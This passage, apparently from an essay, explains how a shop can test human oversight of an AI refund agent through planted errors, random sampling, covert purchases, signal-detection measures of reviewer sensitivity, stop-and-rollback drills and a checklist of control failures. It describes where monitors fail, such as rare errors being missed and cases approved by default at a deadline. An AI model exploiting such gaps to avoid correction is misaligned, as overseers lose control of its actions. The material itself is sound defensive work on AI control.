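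The effect of rare targets on slower work is less clear. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer. When targets appeared in 2% of pictures, the people who could make corrections missed 10% of the targets, compared with 31% for the rest. Many of the misses were therefore hasty key presses by people who had seen the target. But each decision took less than three seconds, and Fleck and Mitroff doubt that such haste explains errors in radiology, where a doctor may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. A refund review takes three minutes, though a reviewer who has stopped reading may click almost as fast as the people in the experiment.

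Attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. It reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that they also produced more false alarms.

Spreading known targets through the work may be as effective. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and people then found more of the real ones. In a later experiment with 81 people and two kinds of target, planting raised overall detection from 69% to 74%. Detection rose by about eight points for the kind that made up 80% of the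 planted targets and by three points for the other kind, a rise that could be chance. Reviewers at a shop that planted only voucher errors might therefore look for those and still miss false photographs.

Two planted refunds a day are too few to have this effect. To raise the share of bad refunds in the queue from 5% to 25%, the shop would have to plant 80 a day, which would take four hours to review and cost $160. If the catch rate then rose by six percentage points, the shop would save about $135. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planted errors are worth using at the shop to measure how attentive reviewers are, but not to make them more attentive.

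### Checking what nobody reviewed

For the 1,700 refunds a day that skip the queue, the shop needs its random sample of 20 a day instead. If it checks 300 refunds over 15 days and finds no errors, the 3/n rule for samples without errors means the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 17 wrong refunds a day worth $2,550.

This also assumes that the people checking the sample notice every error. If they miss a quarter of them, as reviewers did with the planted refunds, the true rate could be about 1.3%, or 23 refunds a day.

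A clean sample is even weaker evidence about a small group within it. About 30 of the 300 would be voucher orders, and finding no errors in 30 is consistent with a rate of up to about 10%. Adding 120 voucher orders to the sample would lower that limit to 2% if they were also clean. The shop should then report the voucher orders separately, because they would otherwise distort the overall rate.

Neither test shows whether the agent sends the right cases to a person, but a covert test can. The TSA runs covert tests in which people try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint, and one of its programmes ran about 6,500 a year. Similarly, an employee of the shop could buy a coffee machine with a voucher and ask for the full price back, to see whether the agent sends her request to a person. She would use her own card so that the shop could easily recover the money.

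Someone outside the refund team should run such tests. According to GAO, the TSA concluded in 2015 that earlier results from one of its two covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates probably overstated screeners' real performance. It then hired a contractor to test independently.

### Separating sensitivity from caution

The catch rate means little without the false-block rate, the share of correct cases that reviewers refuse. The shop can estimate this by having a colleague recheck each reviewer's refusals. If 15 of 300 daily cases contain errors, a catch rate of 75% and a false-block rate of 2% would produce about 17 refusals a day to recheck.

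Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells bad cases from good ones, from caution, which here means how ready he is to refuse. It first converts each rate into a normal score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average that corresponds to that percentage on a bell curve. A rate of 50% has a score of 0, 84% a score of about 1, and 16% a score of about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the scores:

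d′ = score of the catch rate − score of the false-block rate

Marta refuses 6% of wrong refunds and 6% of correct ones, so her d′ is zero. Joel refuses 80% of wrong refunds and 2.1% of correct ones, which gives him a d′ of 0.84 + 2.03, or about 2.9.

Caution can be measured by the average of the same two scores. It is zero when a reviewer misses bad cases at the same rate as he blocks good ones, and negative when he leans towards approving. If a reviewer with a catch rate of 75% and a false-block rate of 2% became less cautious but stayed equally sensitive, his catch rate would be down to 56% by the time his false-block rate fell to 0.5%.

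The counts that Hossain and colleagues published for the Cumulative Consent Ledger and three simpler screens allow the same calculation:

| Screen | Catch rate | False-block rate | d′ | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | −0.75 |
| With exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | −0.56 |
| With instruction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | −0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | −0.19 |

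The better screens raised both the catch rate and the false-block rate. The ledger added 31 points to the catch rate, with a false-block rate of 14.2%. If it had only made people more cautious, and no better at telling the requests apart than they were with the short description, the catch rate at that false-block rate would have been about 57%. So roughly 12 of the 31 points could have come from caution alone, and the other 19 from telling the requests apart better.

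These figures are rough because they pool the decisions of only 20 people per screen. Even if every decision were independent, the gain of 0.5 in d′ from the short description to the ledger could be anywhere from about zero to 1.1, and the difference between the log and the ledger could easily be due to chance.

The distinction helps the shop choose a remedy. If d′ is low, reviewers need better information, more training or more time. If d′ is high but they approve too much, the cause may be a bonus for speed or the rarity of bad cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people became much less ready to report one, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

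The shift was also larger in experiments where people were told after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. The shop should therefore tell reviewers which planted errors they caught or missed, but not give them feedback on every correct approval.

Without feedback, reviewers can instead become too strict as problems become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people expanded it to include items they had previously left out. Refund reviewers seldom learn how a case turned out, so they might start refusing honest customers as fraud declines. The shop would see this in the false-block rate, but not in how reviewers handle the planted errors.

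### Rehearsing a stop and reconstructing a case

A stop control also needs a test with a known answer. On a quiet morning, the shop can make the agent send duplicate refunds of $1 to cards that the shop owns. The supervisor knows that drills happen but not that one is planned for that day. An observer notes when the first duplicate goes out, when it appears in the exception view, when the supervisor presses stop, and when the bank records the last payment leaving. If the sequence takes six minutes, a real fault costing $174 a minute would have cost about $1,040.

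The drill should use the live agent, because a test copy may have different access to the payment service. It should sometimes take place when the usual supervisor is away, and at least once when the person in charge has only a phone.

Staff then test the rollback by cancelling the duplicates, restarting the agent and comparing every affected order with the bank's record. The drill fails if the agent pays again or if the correction changes an order that was already correct. To test a larger rollback without risk, staff can run it on a copy of yesterday's records and count how many valid refunds it would have erased.

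In the last test, two reviewers separately read the records of a finished case that neither has handled. They work out what the agent proposed, what the first reviewer saw, why he changed it, what the shop paid and who could still have reversed it. A colleague who knows the case marks their answers. If both fail on the same question, the record probably lacks the answer. If only one fails, he may need training. Cases several months old are the most useful, since customers often complain late and the software may have deleted part of the record by then.

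### A set of checks for an existing system

Someone judging an existing control interface can use the following checks, which are grouped by the four conditions of control.

| Condition | Check | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can see what the system is doing | Look for the fact that reveals each planted error on the approval screen | Reviewers have to open another program to find it |
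| | Cut off one source of data for the exception view | The view still shows that all is well |
| | Sample actions that ran without review | The sample contains errors that no rule would send to a person |
| They understand it well enough to judge it | Plant errors and recheck refusals | d′ is near zero, or the catch rate is too low to pay for the reviews |
| | Have two people reconstruct a finished case | Neither can explain why the system acted |
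| They have the authority and the means to change it | Ask the newest reviewer to correct a planted case | The screen offers no way to do it, or a manager reverses the correction without a reason |
| | Stop the live system in a drill | Actions continue after the screen reports a stop |
| | Undo the drill and restart | The system repeats an action, or the correction damages good records |
| They have time to act before harm is done | Compare decision times with the time a careful reading takes | Many approvals are faster than anyone could read the screen |
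| | Leave a planted case unanswered until its deadline | The system approves it by default |
| | Time a drill from the first fault to the last action | It takes longer than the period in which staff can still cancel |
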